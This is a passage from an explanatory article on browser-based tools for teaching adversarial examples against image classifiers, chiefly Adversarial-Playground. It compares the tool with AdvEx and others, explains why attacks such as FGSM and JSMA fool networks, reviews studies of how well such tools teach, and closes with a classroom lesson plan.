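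Lin announced the tool in *Real-time adversarial attacks with Tensorflow.js* (2018), writing that to their knowledge it was the first to generate adversarial examples in the browser in real time. It depended on a recent fix to TensorFlow.js, Google's JavaScript version of TensorFlow, which previously could not compute gradients for one of MobileNet's main layer types. It was therefore reasonable for Norton and Qi to use a server in 2017, at least for networks of that kind.

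In 2020, Kenny Song, a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, released adversarial.js, which also runs entirely in the browser. He told TechTalks, in *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool*, that he wanted a demo that could run on a static web page, where users can inspect and change the code. The tool offers digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its attacks include FGSM, JSMA and the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which runs at a reasonable speed even on large images, according to adversarial.js' *Non-Technical FAQ*. Its digit network has a single hidden layer of 128 units and is much simpler than Norton and Qi's.

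Song also found a simpler shortcut than FJSMA. His one-pixel version of JSMA ignores the other classes and changes whichever pixel has the strongest effect on the target class. According to the adversarial.js documentation, it is much faster than JSMA and about as effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Song calls this surprising, but his JSMA uses softmax values, for which the best pair is always the two pixels with the strongest derivatives for the target class. His shortcut uses the same derivatives to pick one pixel at a time, recalculating them after each change.

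Pixel pairs seem to matter more with logits. Combey and colleagues got better results from pairs than from single pixels with their own logit-based variant of JSMA. It is less clear whether logits work better than other outputs. Papernot and colleagues had better results with logits, while Song found them much worse and could not explain why.

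## Using the tool to teach, and judging whether it works

Norton and Qi wanted non-experts to compare a digit before and after an attack and understand why the altered one fools the network. They also wanted security experts to explore further weaknesses, for example by connecting the tool to their own benchmarking software. They tested only speed and evasion rates and did not try the tool with learners, so the argument that it helps people learn depends on its design and on the precedent of TensorFlow Playground, which many classes had used.

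### From seeing the mistake to explaining it

A readable 6 above a chart whose tallest bar is at 5 shows that the network has made a mistake, but not why. The simplest explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that many small changes add up in a weighted sum.

Take a single-layer classifier that only has to tell 3s from 7s. A positive score means 3 and a negative score means 7. Suppose its 784 weights have an average size of 0.01. With ε = 0.25, an attack that moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by

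0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96

A picture that the classifier rates 80% likely to be a 3 has a score of 1.39. The attack lowers this to −0.57, which corresponds to 36%, so the classifier now answers 7. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.25 at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be about 0.25 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.07, 28 times smaller. (These figures ignore clipping, which would remove about half of the attack's shift on a digit whose pixels are all blank or fully inked.)

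Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind that misclassified 1.6% of 3s and 7s before the attack and 99% after it, at ε = 0.25. The attack adds one pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7, because only the signs of the weights matter. People looking at the pattern cannot readily tell that it is related to 3s and 7s.

Adversarial-Playground doesn't display such a pattern. Users can compare pixel values one at a time, but they can't see a picture of the difference between the two images or of the derivatives behind it. They also can't add random noise of the same strength, which would be the quickest way to show that the direction of a change matters more than its size. The tool goes beyond the arithmetic by using a real network with several layers. Users can move the slider to find the strength at which the network's answer changes, which the simple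 sum can't predict for such a network.

The sum also explains FGSM better than it explains JSMA. In Papernot and colleagues' test, JSMA changed about 32 pixels. Raising 32 pixels of average weight from 0 to 1 would shift the score in the example by only 0.32, so JSMA has to find pixels with far more influence than average. A learner who has run both attacks has therefore seen two different ways to fool a network.

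Even for FGSM, the linear explanation is only an approximation. It assumes that a network behaves linearly around a given picture, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts. The study divided the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear, and found many of them, typically more than along lines in random directions. Small changes could still add up much as Goodfellow and colleagues describe if the network slopes the same way on most of the stretches.

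In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential rival explanation, that networks rely on "non-robust features". These are patterns that help predict the right label on ordinary pictures but that small changes to a picture can disrupt. On this view, the network has learned something real about the data that people don't use.

Recent work connects this idea to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with the others, and changing one affects the rest. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran three experiments on toy networks and an image classifier and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference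 Between Features in Superposition* (2025), superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the two accounts through adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to adversarial examples by including them in its training. On artificial data with known robust and non-robust features, the network trained this way dropped exactly the non-robust ones. There is still no single agreed explanation, so a teacher can present the weighted sum as a first explanation, though not as the settled one.

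### Objections from the designers of AdvEx

The most detailed criticism of Adversarial-Playground is in *Panda or not Panda?*, You, Tse and Zhao's 2023 paper on their own teaching tool, AdvEx. Like FGSM Explainer, which You and Tse also worked on, AdvEx is for people who know some machine learning but have not studied attacks.

The AdvEx paper argues that showing two pictures side by side is ineffective when they look identical. But Adversarial-Playground also charts the model's scores, and seeing two very different charts below identical-looking pictures would make the problem especially clear. A teacher interviewed for the paper had a stronger objection, that comparing the pictures doesn't explain why the model gets one of them wrong. AdvEx addresses this with an animated, step-by-step explanation of FGSM, and Adversarial-Playground has nothing similar.

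You and colleagues also worry that changes to MNIST digits are so visible that learners may become too confident in their ability to spot an altered picture. This is a real risk with the tool as Norton and Qi built it, because it uses only digits, which they chose for speed. They suggested adding CIFAR and ImageNet later. Attacks on photographs can use much smaller changes. AdvEx attacks small colour photographs with ε of at most 0.03, less than an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a change of 0.007 made a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

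The remaining objection, which Guo and colleagues share, is that one network and a few pictures don't show how much the results vary. Norton and Qi had seen this problem themselves and suggested offering several trained networks, possibly including hardened ones, so that users could tell effects specific to one network from effects of the attack itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues' results give an idea of what users would see. Adversarial training reduced their network's error rate on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misread 19.6% of digits made to fool the original, and the original misread 40.9% of digits made to fool the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's average confidence on the altered digits it misread was still 81.4%. Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and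 90.4% in two versions.

AdvEx lets learners make this kind of comparison. It places two networks side by side, with bars showing their accuracy before and after the attack. It also plots the test pictures as dots, which move and change colour as the network's output for them changes. AdvEx can cover so many pictures because it runs the attacks in advance at a few fixed strengths, but learners can't try strengths in between, which Adversarial-Playground allows.

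You and colleagues compare both tools with Bluff, which Nilaksh Das and colleagues presented in 2020. Bluff highlights the neurons and connections that an attack exploits, so it comes closer to showing where inside a network the mistake arises than Adversarial-Playground does. You and colleagues object that this approach is hard to extend to other kinds of network and consider Bluff more suitable for people interested in low-level detail. A before-and-after picture is easier to follow in a first lesson.

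### What a test with learners involves

In their study of AdvEx, You and colleagues did test the tool on 12 university students. The students first took a quiz with five questions on attacks and four on basic machine learning. They then had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore FGSM in AdvEx, though they spent only 16 minutes exploring on average. A second quiz repeated the nine questions and added ten more on attacks.

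The main analysis leaves out two students who had scored below 50% on the basic questions. The other ten averaged 50% on the attack questions before using AdvEx and 93%, or 14 out of 15, at the end of the hour. With all 12 included, the averages were 52% and 90%.

It is much less clear how much of the gain came from the visualization. The study had no control group, and AdvEx includes written explanations that might have taught the same things on their own. The two averages also come from different sets of questions, five in the first quiz and 15 in the second. The improvement on the nine repeated questions was statistically significant too, but students may do better on questions they have already seen, especially when they know another quiz is coming.

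The study did not compare AdvEx with Adversarial-Playground either. Because the older tool has only a fraction of AdvEx's functions, You and colleagues considered such a comparison unfair. But that difference is a good reason to compare them, because if learners did just as well with the older tool's two pictures and two charts, they would not need AdvEx's extra functions.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared seven neural network visualization tools, including TensorFlow Playground and their own NeuroViz, though none dealt with adversarial examples. Thirty-one graduate students tried each tool for five to seven minutes, in random order so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one tool. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 81.0 and TensorFlow Playground 77.8, which was not a significant difference. The result is encouraging for Norton and Qi, who modelled their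 tool on TensorFlow Playground, but the students rated usability, effort and trust and took no test of what they had learned.

Having every participant try every tool also suits a study of usability better than one of learning. Students carry answers they learned from one tool to the next, so a study of learning needs a separate group for each tool.

It also needs precise goals. *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2026) sets these out for a classroom game. Children aged 10 to 15 hold up props or change their appearance in front of a camera to make a classifier report a chosen label with high confidence. In one example, the classifier labels an empty glass as an astronaut, perhaps because every astronaut in the training pictures has a round visor. One goal is for children to understand that a confident prediction may be wrong. A quiz could easily test this, but Hilke and colleagues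 have left evaluating what children learn for later work.

A fair test of Adversarial-Playground would randomly assign learners either to the tool or to a page with the same explanations and still pictures. Both groups would spend the same amount of time and answer the same questions before, immediately after and a few weeks later. Some questions should require learners to explain, for example, why random noise of the same strength rarely fools a classifier, since they can answer simpler questions by remembering what was on the screen. If scores varied as much as they did before students used AdvEx, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, each group would need about 45 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the 5% significance level.

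### Evidence of use

There is little evidence that the tool reached many classrooms. In April 2025, Norton and Qi's code repository had 130 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and 30 forks, or copies. These figures show some interest among programmers, but they don't measure use in lessons or count people who used a hosted copy.

Fang presented the work to deep2Read, the reading group of Qi's own group, apparently in 2018. Her slides, *Summary of Paper*, cover the design, the speed tests and the plans for extensions, but do not describe anyone learning with the tool.

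Hohman and colleagues later mentioned Adversarial-Playground in their survey, and two other groups, Guo and colleagues and You and colleagues, discussed it as a tool they wanted to improve on. Before building AdvEx, You and colleagues interviewed three people who had studied adversarial attacks and three who taught the subject, and none of the six had used a visualization tool for such attacks. Six people are too few to estimate how widely teachers used Adversarial-Playground, but they were the kind of people it was meant for.

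### A lesson with the tool

The following lesson suits learners who already know what training data, labels and scores are. Learners should write down each prediction before clicking the button. Hilke and colleagues point out that people tend to look more closely at a system when its output differs from what they expected.

| What to run | What to predict first | Misreading to watch for |
|---|---|---|
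| FGSM on the 6, from the lowest strength upwards | When will the answer change, and to which digit? | "The attack failed at a low strength, so the network is safe." |
| FGSM on the other seed images | Will they all need the same strength? | "This 6 is typical of all 6s." |
| JSMA from 7 to 8, then from 0 to 1 | Which attack is more likely to succeed? | "It missed the target, so the network read the digit correctly." |
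| A successful JSMA attack again, with a higher Υ | Will the picture change? | "25% means the same thing for both attacks." |
| JSMA on the misread 9, with 9 as the target | Can an attack correct a mistake? | "A wrong answer always means that someone has altered the picture." |

After the first FGSM run, the teacher can work through the sum that gives 1.96 and ask what would happen if every pixel moved at random. Learners should answer before they see the 0.07. They may think a tall bar means the network is probably right, so it helps to ask them to find the tallest bar they can over a wrong digit.

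The class can pool its results to see some of what a single result hides. Twenty-five learners can cover all 99 combinations of seed image and JSMA target in about four runs each. A shared table of successes and failures shows which digits are easy to turn into which others, at least for this network and these 11 pictures. The software dates from 2017, so anyone planning such a lesson should set up and test a copy well in advance.

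The lesson should end with a photograph, using one of the browser-based tools. The teacher asks learners to pick out the altered version and say how sure they are before revealing the answer. Learners who easily spotted the grey haze on the digits may find this much harder.
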